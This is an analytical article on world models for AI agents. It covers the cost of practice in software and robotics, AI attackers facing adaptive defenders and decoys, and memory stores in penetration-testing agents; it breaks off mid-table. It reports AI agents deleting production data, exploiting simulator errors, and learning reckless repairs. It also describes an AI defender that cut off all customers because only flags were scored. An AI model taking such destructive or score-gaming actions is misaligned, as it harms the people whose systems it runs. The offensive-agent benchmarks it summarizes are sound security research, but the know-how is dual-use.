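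Critics accepted part of this. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that "a startling amount of intelligent activity" needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts would be limited in what it could do. A robot that only wanders and avoids obstacles can also correct most wrong turns a moment later. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, recommended studying software agents instead, because experiments with them took less money, effort and expertise. Easy feedback changed how his group's agent for the Unix operating system planned, but the agent still had to plan with incomplete information and switch between planning and acting.

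### What a capable agent's choices reveal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from Brooks's position and proves a result against it. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the transition probabilities never change and every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

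A goal in their setup is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order. Each sub-goal might be to reach a certain state at the next step or eventually. A goal can also include several lists, any one of which the agent may complete. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *d*) times the best possible chance, where *d* is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and *d* is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

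Theorem 1 applies when *n* is greater than 1. It states that the agent's choices alone are enough to estimate every transition probability in the environment. If the true probability is *P*, the error is at most:

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*))]

The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a service has stopped, and an attempt to restart it works 80% of the time. A researcher tells the agent to make 25 attempts, stopping the service again after each success. The agent achieves the goal if it begins with action A and then has at most *k* successes, or if it begins with action B and then has more than *k*. Its first action commits it to one of these options before it has seen any results. The researcher repeats the test for each value of *k*.

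| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 22% | 78% | B |
| 19 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 20 | 58% | 42% | A |
| 21 | 77% | 23% | A |

The best choice switches from B to A at *k* = 20, and 20 ÷ 25 gives the true probability of 0.8. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 may choose the less likely option only if it is at least 90% as likely as the other. None of these pairs of options is that close, so the agent must also switch at *k* = 20.

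Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the first action uses one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. With *n* = 51 and *d* = 0.1, the formula limits the error to at most about 0.105 when *P* is 0.5, and to zero when *P* is 0 or 1. If a restart always works, 25 attempts can't produce 20 or fewer successes, so an agent that chose that option would never achieve the goal. Even an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best one can't make that choice. For deterministic transitions, which are common in software, any agent that meets the theorem's conditions must encode the exact rule in its choices.

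The requirement is looser for random events. To guarantee an error below 0.01 at *P* = 0.5, the agent would have to handle goals of more than 5,500 sub-goals at the same failure rate. An agent can also miss rare events entirely. If a restart corrupts a file once in 1,000 attempts, the error bound at depth 51 is about 0.007, nearly seven times the probability of corruption, so the agent could act as though it never happened.

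Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the procedure still worked well. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Because these agents already planned with a learned model, the experiment is evidence that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices, not that an agent built without a model will develop one.

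### Immediate goals and hidden states

Theorem 2 is about agents that only have to achieve a goal with their next action. Even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices don't narrow the possible values of any transition probability. The agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be equally good whatever the probabilities were.

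This leaves room for robots like Allen, which chose its next action after each sensor reading. But meeting a series of immediate goals completes a long task only if the goals are the right ones. Someone who always takes the corridor pointing toward a maze's exit can reach a dead end, and needs something like a map to avoid it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed two of the original assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, as language models usually do, provided its failure rate is below one half. Above that rate, it could toss a coin between the two options every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is weaker than the original. For the same 25 attempts and failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.19 at *P* = 0.5, and for a deterministic transition it is about 0.06 instead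 of zero.

The agent also no longer has to see the state, and can even receive the same observation whatever happens. The goals refer to the true state, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. It only has to predict well at the start which outcome is more likely. After that first choice, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually get wherever it needs to go.

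Cifuentes points out that penalizing slow success might make the result false. The result can also fail for goals that refer only to what the agent observes. For example, an agent told to make a status page turn green may not need to know how the service behind the page works. It would need to know if it were told to make the service work for customers, because the page could be wrong.

### What feedback can and cannot replace

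The agents in the original theorem already have perfect feedback, since they see the complete state after every action. They still need a model because the first action commits them before any feedback arrives. Richens and colleagues mention that this would matter in nature for an animal that can't learn by repeated attempts because failure might kill it. If the agent in the restart example could practice on a copy of the service, it could count the successes before choosing. It would still need to know the probability of success, but it could learn it a minute before the decision rather than during training.

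Feedback after the first action can also help a lot. Suppose an agent predicts the effect of each command correctly 99% of the time, and one wrong prediction ruins everything after it. If it sends 100 commands without checking the results, it has a 37% chance of getting them all right. If it checks after every ten commands and can return to the last good point, each group of ten has a 90% chance of being right, and the agent finishes after about 111 commands on average. It predicts no better than before, but it only needs to be right for ten commands in a row.

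Fast feedback can replace prediction only if an error is visible at the next check and the agent can go back. Suppose an agent has four hours to move a large database, but the move would take six. Even if the copying is deterministic and every check shows that the tables arrived intact, the agent should not have started. It needed an accurate estimate of how long the whole job would take, either from its own model or from a rehearsal.

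Live networks break most of the assumptions behind the original theorem.

| Assumption | How a live network can break it |
|---|---|
| The agent sees the whole state | Filters and permissions hide much of the network |
| The transition probabilities stay the same | Administrators install updates and change settings |
| Every state can be reached from every other | Nobody can restore deleted data without a backup, or make a published password secret again |
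| The agent has unlimited time | Sessions expire and maintenance periods end |
| The agent does well at every goal up to a given depth | A language model may do well at one long task and fail at another of the same length |

The theorem therefore can't prove that an agent working in a live network has an accurate model of it, though the agent may still need one. Richens and colleagues expect partial observability to make a general agent's job harder. They also expect agents to need some learning during the task when they can't learn a good model beforehand. That learning can go only as fast as the environment responds. A single program on an isolated machine is much closer to the theorem's setting than a company's whole network.

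### Why trials are cheap in software

Much of software's advantage comes from copying. A snapshot records the contents of a machine's disk, and often its memory, so an agent can try something and then restore the machine's earlier state. It can also start 20 machines from the same snapshot and try a different repair on each, without having to predict which will work. If each repair independently has a 10% chance of working, there is an 88% chance that at least one will.

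The agent still has to recognize which repair worked, and software can often do that automatically. A test program might send the repaired service 1,000 requests and compare the replies with the correct ones. Without such a test, the agent would have no good reason to choose any of the 20 altered machines.

The same arrangement is useful for training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, a test checks which attempts succeeded, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Here, fast trials mainly help the agent acquire a world model rather than replace one. Once trained, the agent may need fewer trials to solve a similar problem.

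*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues that the time and resources needed for each attempt explain where AI agents have succeeded. Agents surpassed people at Go and did extremely well in mathematics and programming competitions, where each attempt needed little of either. They lagged behind in robotics, laboratory science and machine learning engineering, where an attempt could take hours, days or months. In this position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Yang says these demands have become a bigger obstacle than learning algorithms or model design.

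Machine learning engineering is the most informative case here because it is entirely digital, like a programming competition, but testing an idea may require training a model for days. Slow progress there would suggest that language models' success in software owes as much to fast trials as to text. The evidence is only suggestive, because competitions also have clearer questions and definite answers. Since Yang wrote, AI agents have taken on a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, so slow trials have not stopped progress.

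### What a trial costs a robot

A robot can't undo an attempt by restoring a snapshot. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) notes that each attempt on real hardware takes time, wears the motors and, if the robot leaves things in a state it can't recover from, needs a person's attention. Researchers have partly automated resets by training a second behavior that puts everything back, or by choosing tasks that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer. This reduces the human work, but each reset still takes time and moves the joints. A better practice schedule would weigh improvement against time, joint movement and human help. *Practice Is Not Free* proposes a reward that subtracts all three from improvement, but its first experiments had not yet tested that full version.

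Supervision limits how much a robot can practice, even when it rarely needs help. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) describes human supervisors as a bottleneck because constant watching is tiring and expensive. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), one operator supervised four robots for 6 to 8.5 hours to collect 600 recorded attempts. The 300 demonstrations used to start the training had already taken about 32 hours of human work. Six hundred attempts is few for a software agent, which can train overnight on many machines.

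Robotics researchers therefore move as much practice as they can into simulation. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) compares real and simulated demonstrations for teaching a robot arm to place objects. A person operating the arm remotely needed about 48 seconds per demonstration, including putting the objects back. One graphics processor generated 2,000 simulated demonstrations in two hours, or one every 3.6 seconds, after about half an hour of mostly unattended preparation. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), collecting 200 real demonstrations of opening a drawer took about two working days. A robot trained on 20 real demonstrations and about 11 unattended hours of simulation did better than one trained on all 200.

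Failures in simulation also take little time and damage no hardware. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained simulated walking robots on four ordinary processor cores. Training one of them, the four-legged Ant, took about 5 hours of computing, equivalent to 111 hours of movement on a real robot. Ant fell 17,723 times in a preliminary stage that taught it to recover from trouble. A real robot would have needed repairs long before that. However, the amount of practice depends heavily on the method, and *SafeExplorer* mentions an earlier experiment that used only about 20 minutes of real-world training.

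These figures are hard to compare. *Mulligan* (2026) found that some research teams count individual movements and others count whole attempts, and that they treat resets differently when reporting training time. *Zetta-RSR* leaves simulation setup out of its total, while *Beyond Imitation* reports that setup took about one day for four tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends recording robot-hours, human-hours and computing hours separately, and including the hours spent on failed attempts in the total for each success.

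Simulation gives robots some of software's advantages, but a simulated drawer only approximates the friction of a real one. A software agent can practice in a nearly exact copy of its environment using few resources, as long as the copy includes everything that matters to the task.

### Slow and misleading feedback

Slow feedback delays training and also makes results harder to learn from. Yang explains that many copies of an agent usually act at once while a central program keeps updating the model. If the result of an action arrives hours late, the current agent may differ greatly from the one that acted. Training methods correct for this by multiplying the result by the current agent's probability of taking that action divided by the old agent's. If this ratio grows by 5% with each update, it exceeds 11 after 50 updates, and a few old results can then dominate the training. Common methods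 prevent this by limiting the ratio, but the agent may then learn almost nothing from the late results.

Even in purely digital work, researchers have gone back to prediction when trials are slow or take many resources. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a language model reads records of earlier AI experiments and predicts how well new ideas will work. The researchers run only a few of the most promising experiments and add the results to the records, which improves later predictions. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) recommends using world models in general this way, to try an action with few resources before making a move that takes many or can't be undone.

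Quick feedback can also be wrong. Suppose the agent with 20 copied machines uses a test that accepts every good repair and 5% of the bad ones. On average, two repairs work and 18 don't, and the test accepts about one of the 18, so nearly a third of the accepted repairs are bad. Making more copies would not lower that share, because the accepted bad repairs would increase along with the good ones. Other errors, such as a scheduled job that fails overnight, show up only after the test has finished.

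Convenient measurements can also mislead robot researchers. *Practice Is Not Free* reports that a standard measure of prediction error on held-out data got worse while the robot became more successful in the real world. Stopping training when the error began to rise would have produced a less successful robot.

### From practice to live systems

An agent sometimes can't test an action on a live system without real consequences. Yang gives the example of an agent learning to use a computer through somebody's real account, where it could move money or take other irreversible actions. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's machine would not bring the money back, unsend an email or remove a suspicious login from a bank's records. AI agents have also deleted production data, which working services depend on. An intruder has even less control, because it usually can't take a snapshot of somebody else's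 network.

Yang therefore recommends training agents in a realistic imitation of the computer and the internet. A world model could draw the screens of a shopping site or write code that behaves like the site, and an agent could press every button without buying anything. But whoever builds the imitation usually can't see the real site's private code, so the imitation only approximates what happens after the agent presses "pay". Two sites can look identical but respond differently when a bank declines the card.

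Yang also warns that agents can learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes. Even without such learning, almost none of the simulated successes in Long and colleagues' ALFWorld test held up on replay. A copy that runs the real software avoids some of these errors, but it may lack old data and connections to other companies as well as live traffic. Its designers also tend to choose tasks that have a solution and an automatic test. Results from cyber ranges need the same caution. Yang proposes using the live system sparingly to test the agent and collect data, then using the results to correct both the world model and the agent.

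Practice can also teach an agent to take too much risk. If every training session ends with a restored snapshot, destroying a disk has no worse consequences for the agent than a typing mistake, unless the designers add a penalty. An agent trained this way may learn to try the fastest repair first, which is a good strategy when it has 20 disposable copies but could destroy a company's records when it is working on the only copy.

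## Defenders who adapt

Restoring a snapshot brings back the same passwords and firewall rules, but in a guarded network a defender may change them while an agent is working, perhaps in response to what the agent just did. The agent could correctly predict how every program on the network behaves and still be wrong about what its next command will do, because the result also depends on what the defender has noticed and decided to do.

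Researchers often describe this situation as a partially observable stochastic game, which extends the POMDP to two or more players. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) sets one up for a company network. At each step the attacker and the defender both choose an action, and the transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Each player has its own observations, and whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. That last assumption is a simplification, because a defender who shuts down the payroll system to stop an intruder can leave both sides worse off.

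An attacker could try to treat the defender as one more part of the environment. Its transition function would then be an average over the defender's possible actions, *d*:

*T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> Pr(*d*) × *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *d*)

Here *P* is the network's response to both actions, and Pr(*d*) is the chance that the defender chooses *d*, given what the defender has seen. If the defender always followed the same rule, such as locking an account after five wrong passwords, the attacker would face an ordinary POMDP with the defender's suspicions as part of the hidden state. But a defender who learns how the attacker behaves can adopt a different rule, which changes the attacker's transition function even though every program on the network still runs the same code.

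The defender has a modeling problem too. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) uses a game with only three states: no intrusion, intrusion under way, and game over. The defender sees alerts but can't be sure an attacker is there. The attacker knows the state and everything the defender sees and does. This is a sensible worst case for designing defenses, but real intruders rarely know so much. In a similar game in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), finding the best reply to a fixed opponent is a partially observed decision problem (a POMDP) for the defender and a fully observed one for the attacker.

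### A credential that stops working

Suppose an intruding agent has a stolen password that opens three servers. The defender initially puts the chance of an intruder at 1%, and will revoke the password if that chance rises above 50%. An alert about an unusual login is 30 times as likely when there is an intruder as when there is not, so two alerts are enough for the defender to revoke the password.

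| Time | What happens | Defender's belief in an intruder | Agent's record | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The agent logs in to all three servers, and one login sets off an alert | 23% | Password opens three servers | It does |
| 2:20 | The agent logs in to one server again and sets off another alert | 90% | Password opens three servers | It does |
| 2:25 | The defender revokes the password | 90% | Password opens three servers | It opens none |
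| 2:40 | The agent's next login fails | 90% | Uncertain | It opens none |

The agent's record was correct at 2:00, but its own logins led the defender to make a single decision that made all three entries wrong at once. Configuration drift also makes records inaccurate, but usually for reasons unrelated to the agent.

The failed login at 2:40 is also hard to interpret. The server may be down, the password may have expired on schedule, or the defender may have revoked it. If the defender revoked it, the agent has reason to doubt the rest of its record too. Even a successful login would not prove that nobody had noticed the intrusion, because a defender can leave a password active and watch what the agent does. To judge how reliable its record is, the agent needs some idea of what the defender believes, and the defender is also forming beliefs about the agent.

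An automatic defense can do this much faster. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) connected a fake login service to a gateway that controlled access to invented records. An attacking program held a valid access token, but after it logged in to the fake service, the gateway refused its next request for the records. The sequence took at most 303 milliseconds. A legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. In a separate trial, three agents running on a small language model each used a planted credential, and the gateway cut them off. They sent 58 more requests, all of which failed, and some tried the same credential again minutes later.

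### Decoys and human attackers

The planted credential was a decoy. Decoys can also be fake machines or files. No legitimate user should need one, so anyone who touches it looks suspicious. Decoys also mislead an attacker before any defender has reacted.

The main experiment on people is the Tularosa study. In *The Tularosa study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues said they believed it was the largest of its kind with professionals who test security by attacking. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues) reports that 138 of these professionals spent a full day trying to penetrate a test network. The researchers gave some participants a network with decoys, and told some that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was any. They then compared how far the four resulting groups got, including one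 with neither decoys nor a warning.

Decoys combined with a warning had the greatest effect on the attackers. A later summary, *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022), reports that decoys slowed and confused experienced attackers.

The true warning didn't help, probably because participants learned from it that some machines might be fake but not which ones, so they still didn't know what to do next. If a network has 25 real machines and 50 convincing decoys, an attacker who picks three machines at random has only a 3.4% chance of avoiding the decoys, and one who knows about the decoys has to doubt the real machines as well. The study varied the decoys and the warning, so it provides little evidence about defenders who change the network during an attack.

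### Decoys and AI agents

Language models fall for decoys too. *Perry* (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten times against a network without decoys and ten times against each of three arrangements with them. The model stole data in two of the runs without decoys and in none of the others. Those counts alone are weak evidence, because if any one arrangement had no effect, both successes would still fall in the ten runs without decoys, rather than the ten with that arrangement, about 24% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the model spent about 90% of its commands on decoys.

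Newer models are much better attackers, but decoys have still worked against them. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a language model read an application's source code and planned where to put the decoys. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without decoys and in 5 of 40 with them. In one test set, decoys reduced the successes of ARTEX, an attack framework that intruders have used in real break-ins, from 15 in 20 tasks to none.

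ARTEX also reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks with decoys. In five runs it correctly called one item a decoy but reported another planted secret as real, so knowing that a network contains decoys was evidently not enough to identify each one.

Decoy placement matters a great deal. In Ghifiardi's first test, the decoys sat beside a real leaked service key. The agent ignored them, used the key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the service, with 20 sessions each.

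| Version | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the gateway cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed | 0 | 0 |
| Leak replaced with a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

Ghifiardi concluded that closing the leak prevented the theft and the decoy only detected the attacker. That is right for this service, but closing the leak had already reduced thefts to zero, so the test could not have shown any further benefit from the decoy. A real network usually has weaknesses that its owners haven't found, and a decoy might stop an attacker who uses one of them.

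Decoys can also catch legitimate AI agents. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, one such agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose the planted key, and the gateway cut it off. An agent doing ordinary operations work may therefore have to predict how the defenses will react to it.

### AI agents on both sides

A live defender can respond to each of an attacker's moves, while a decoy stays where someone put it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an attacker on the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. The flags in the table are pieces of hidden text that prove an attacker reached a particular place.

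| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | Smaller model defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hosts, defender on one host | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags | 4 flags |
| 6 hosts, defender controls all | 6 of 6 flags | 0 flags | 0 flags |
| 30 hosts, defender on one host | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 flags | 18 to 20 flags |
| 30 hosts, defender controls all | 20 of 30 flags | 0 flags | 0 flags |
| Company network | 11 hosts in 4 h 11 min | 6 hosts in 12 h 9 min | 11 hosts in 4 h 45 min |
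| Two linked organizations | 16 hosts in about 48 h | 0 hosts in 6 h 53 min | 0 hosts in 4 h 39 min |

A defender on a single host helped little, because the attacker could use another machine with the same weakness. The zeros for defenders who controlled every host overstate their success. On the 30-host network, these defenders blocked so much traffic that nobody could reach any of the servers. The score counted only flags, so cutting off customers as well carried no penalty.

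The company network is the most informative case. The Opus defender changed every password in the central directory and blocked the attacker's address, which made much of what the attacker could have learned useless. But it left the factory password on the monitoring system, whose logs had recorded the commands that set the new passwords. The attacker read the new passwords in those logs and took over the directory. It could look them up instead of predicting them, much as an administrator's agent looks up a server's memory limit. The attack still took almost three times as long.

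Fast detection alone was not enough. On the same network, the smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus took about two hours. But alias2-mini changed none of the directory's passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took over as many hosts as it had with no defender.

The result for the two linked organizations is harder to credit to the defenders. With no defender, the attacker compromised 16 hosts, but that took several sessions over four days, and one session of 4 hours 10 minutes compromised only three. The smaller model put many of its firewall rules on the wrong machine, and the attacker still made no progress. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute that mainly to strong passwords and login limits already in place. Opus did detect the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. On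 this network and the company's, the defenders also had administrative passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start.

Other tests have penalized defenders for the disruption they cause. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders across 134 simulated attacks. The defender that best limited the attackers' damage also received the highest penalties for its own actions. A more cautious defender that disabled fewer machines had the best overall score.

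In CyberArena, agents attack and defend at the same time. According to a Chinese press account, 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), 12 combinations of model and scaffold played 466 matches. Each match had three 20-minute rounds, and agents lost points if their repairs broke their own service. The organizers picked 30 tasks that three models had all solved alone against undefended targets. By the third round, GPT-5.6 Sol was succeeding on 52% of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 on 37% and GLM-5.3 on 35%. Repairs by the opponent explain part of the drop, but when working alone the models also had two tries at each task and no service of their own to protect.

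These defenders can make an attacker's knowledge out of date within minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol's median time to its first repair was 2.3 minutes, while the others' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3. In one match, Sol captured Opus 4.8's flag after 0.7 minutes and repaired its own service half a minute later. Opus had found the same flaw and two variants, but it combined the fixes and installed them only after 18.9 minutes.

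Neither side had a clear advantage in earlier contests. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) ran attacking and defending agents at the same time. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports on 23 contests, in which defenders repaired 54.3% of the flaws and attackers gained a first foothold 28.3% of the time. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a defense counted only if it prevented every intrusion and kept the service running.

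There is very little public evidence on how frontier models perform when attacking networks guarded by human teams. Anthropic has entered Claude in security competitions, but the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, for example, tests a model as a defender, since teams protect networks from live attackers. The AI defenders described above are an imperfect substitute for a human team, which may be slower but may also know the network's history and be able to call the person whose account shows unusual activity.

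### Whether the difficulty is digital or social

A defended network is clearly harder to model than a falling plate, which falls the same way however many times a robot has tried to catch it. But a robot in a kitchen may also have to deal with a child who grabs the plate, and a driver has to predict whether a pedestrian will wait. In sport and war, opponents try to make such predictions fail.

A penalty kick in soccer shows that the difficulty of predicting an opponent may have little to do with physics. If a kicker shoots left 70% of the time, a goalkeeper who has worked this out can dive to that side every time and guess correctly 70% of the time. A kicker who is equally good on both sides does better to choose between them at random with equal odds. Then a goalkeeper who has to dive before the kick cannot guess correctly more than half the time, however long they have studied the kicker.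 When both opponents play well, even the best possible world model may give only probabilities.

The same problem arises in contests without physical objects or network intrusion. *CodeClash* (2025) has language models write programs that compete at poker, simulated tank duels and other games. One challenge is to work out an opponent's strategy from the logs and decide how to change the program in response.

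This supports the view that the difficulty is social. A fair comparison would match an unattended server with an unattended plate, and a guarded network with a guarded building. Guards make both the network and the building harder to predict, so they are not a reason to think that software itself needs more world modeling than physical objects do.

But software gives an opponent unusual powers. A network defender can revoke a password on hundreds of machines at once and fill the network with convincing decoys, while a goalkeeper can't move or copy the goal and needs time to cross it. The defender's main constraint is often the need to keep services running for everyone else. An agent facing such a defender needs to understand people and organizations, but needs to know very little about how physical objects move.

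### Whether anyone responds in time

Defenders' ability to adapt doesn't matter if an attacker finishes before they react. LeCun attributed recent attacks on Korean financial firms partly to a lack of security expertise, and a company without that expertise may not read its alerts until morning. An agent attacking such a company still has to discover the network's hidden state, but the network may change little during the attack.

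Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model took 5 hours 18 minutes in its fastest run through the hardest range built by the UK's AI Security Institute, where no security team was watching. Suppose a real intrusion took as long, and the defenders were equally likely to notice it in any given hour. If they took two hours on average to notice, the attacker would have about a 7% chance of finishing first. If they took a day on average, the chance would be 80%, and if they took ten days, 98%.

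An attack can continue after it is noticed, as it did on the company network. But AI defenders could make continuous monitoring affordable for organizations with nobody on duty at night. In the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, one Opus agent defended all 30 hosts for an hour using $1.31 of model time, though it did so by making the servers unreachable. To be useful to a business, it would have to block the intruder while keeping the servers available to customers.

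## Keeping track of state outside the model

The agent whose password stopped working at 2:25 still had a record that the password opened three servers. In most AI agents, the scaffold keeps such records. This is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. The part of the scaffold that holds what the agent has learned, whether a file, task tree or database, is called an external state store. Human operators similarly use notes and diagrams to keep track of what they have learned.

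A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it often overlooks facts buried in that text. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that ran 108 commands on a simulated network and accumulated a history of 54,000 tokens, including one reply with more than 30,000 characters of file paths. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how such clutter affected three models from 2024. The researchers padded the history with old tool output and had the models follow instructions that depended on earlier findings. Accuracy was 94% when the history filled 40% of the window, 78% at 60% and 61% at 80%.

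### From observation to decision

Suppose an agent has to update a program on 20 servers. The table follows one fact through its store.

| Step | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The agent checks server 7 and gets 3,000 lines back | The reply leaves out what matters |
| Extract | It picks out one fact, that the disk is 94% full | It overlooks or misreads the line |
| Write | The scaffold records "server 7, disk 94% full, 14:05" | It files the fact under server 1 |
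| Retrieve | Two hours later, the agent looks up server 7 before updating it | It doesn't look, or searches for the wrong name |
| Decide | It frees some space before starting the update | The disk has filled up since 14:05 |

Small error rates add up when an agent relies on stored notes. Suppose an entry is correct when written 95% of the time, a correct entry is still true later 95% of the time, and the agent retrieves it when needed 95% of the time. If these are independent, the agent has the fact it needs about 86% of the time. If a decision depends on five such facts, the agent has about a 46% chance of having them all.

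A fact can fail to reach the store. In *Staying on the Attack Path*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested VulnBot, an agent in which several language models share notes in plain text. The text VulnBot was looking for appeared in the middle of a long reply, but its summary recorded only that it had collected information about environment variables, so the later steps could not use the text.

### Four kinds of store

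A notes file is the simplest store. A task tree outlines what the agent has done and what remains. PentestGPT, an early penetration testing agent, kept one as text for its language model to read and update. A shared blackboard lets several agents read and add to the same record. A graph database stores facts as points and the relations between them as links, and can search for a route from one fact to another. Some stores combine these designs, such as the blackboard that Wang and colleagues built, which is also a graph.

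| Store | Wrong entry | Stale entry | Missed retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | Nothing checks a note before the agent saves it | An old note sits beside a newer one that contradicts it | The agent has to reread the file or search for the right word |
| Task tree | A failed task marked "done" never gets a second try | The plan stays the same after the facts behind it change | A fact found on one branch doesn't appear on the branch that needs it |
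| Shared blackboard | One agent's mistake misleads all the others | An agent acts on something that another agent has just changed | An agent reads only the part about its own task |
| Graph database | One false link can create many routes that don't exist | One change in the network can break many links | A missing link hides a real route |

Designers have partial remedies for these failures. Deng and colleagues' PentestGPT v2 timestamps every entry. When it finds a new credential, it reconsiders branches of its task tree that it had abandoned for lack of one. In *Thinking in Graphs*, the independent researcher dos Santos (2026) gives each finding a confidence between 0 and 1 and keeps unconfirmed findings out of route calculations. Even so, part of the database computes routes from a snapshot. If the agent adds a link without refreshing the snapshot, the routes come from an old graph even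 though the database is up to date.

Wang and colleagues add only verified facts to their graph and never change them. This stops a confused model from overwriting something true, but it works less well for facts that can change. "The password opens three servers" becomes false when a defender revokes the password, whereas "the password worked at 2:00" stays true. They describe the graph as an external belief state, but it lacks a central feature of one because it can't record uncertain beliefs, such as an 8% chance that a host is running some service.

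Verification doesn't protect a store from decoys either. Deng and colleagues point out that PentestGPT v2 can't tell a convincing fake service from a real one, so it may record false information that a defender planted.

### Why penetration testing agents fail

Deng and colleagues started with 28 systems published between 2023 and 2025. Only ten used a language model to carry out attacks and had published technical details, and they ran five of those. They used three benchmarks: 104 web security tasks, 13 separate machines, and a simulated company network with five hosts.

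They then examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each system. Two researchers classified the failures independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. If the agent chose a sound approach but couldn't carry it out, they called the failure a capability gap. If it had already used its tools successfully but then lost track of the task, they called it a planning and state failure.

| Failure | Type | Share of failed runs |
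|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong command syntax | Capability gap | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | Capability gap | 16% |
| Forgot something it had found | Planning and state | 18% |
| Committed too early to one approach | Planning and state | 16% |
| Kept exploring without acting on what it had found | Planning and state | 12% |
| Completed separate stages but failed to connect them | Planning and state | 12% |

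Capability gaps therefore made up 42% of the failures, and planning and state failures made up the other 58%. Forgetting alone accounted for 18% of all failures. Some failures to connect stages also came from lost information, but even if all of them did, memory problems would explain at most 30% of the total. An agent with a perfect external record could still commit too early to a bad idea.

The mix of failures changed with task length. Most web tasks took one to three steps, and 68% of web failures were capability gaps. On the company network, where success took five to ten steps, 79% were planning and state failures. The benchmarks also involve different kinds of software, so length may not explain the whole difference.

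Deng and colleagues blame most planning and state failures on agents' inability to judge how hard a task is while they are working on it. PentestGPT v2 therefore calculates a difficulty score for each approach it is considering:

Difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

*H* is the estimated number of steps remaining, scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the other approaches. *E* is the strength of the evidence for this approach, *C* is the share of the context window already in use, and *S* is the success rate of earlier attempts. If the score is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information, and if it is below 0.3, the agent acts. For scores in between, the language model decides. The agent abandons an approach whose score is still above 0.8 after three attempts.

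For example, an approach with *H* = 0.8, *E* = 0.5, *C* = 0.5 and *S* = 0.2 scores 0.65, so the agent keeps exploring. If it then finds strong evidence and a shorter route, and its next attempts go well, the values might change to *H* = 0.2, *E* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.6. The score falls to 0.27 and the agent acts. Three of the four inputs come from records of what has happened, but the language model predicts *H*. In a pilot study, these predictions were off by an average of 4.2 steps, though they ranked the approaches fairly well.

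According to Deng and colleagues, adding difficulty estimates reduced planning and state failures from 58% to 27% and left capability gaps unchanged. If both percentages are measured against the original number of failures, about 31 of every 100 failures disappeared. They can't be shares of the failures that remained, because those would have to add up to 100%. The researchers mention this result only in their introduction, without a breakdown by system or benchmark, so it is weaker evidence than their other results.

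### What happens when researchers add or remove a store

Deng and colleagues also added the parts of PentestGPT v2 one at a time, using GPT-5.2 as the language model.

| Version | Web tasks solved | Machines taken over, of 13 | Company hosts taken over, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
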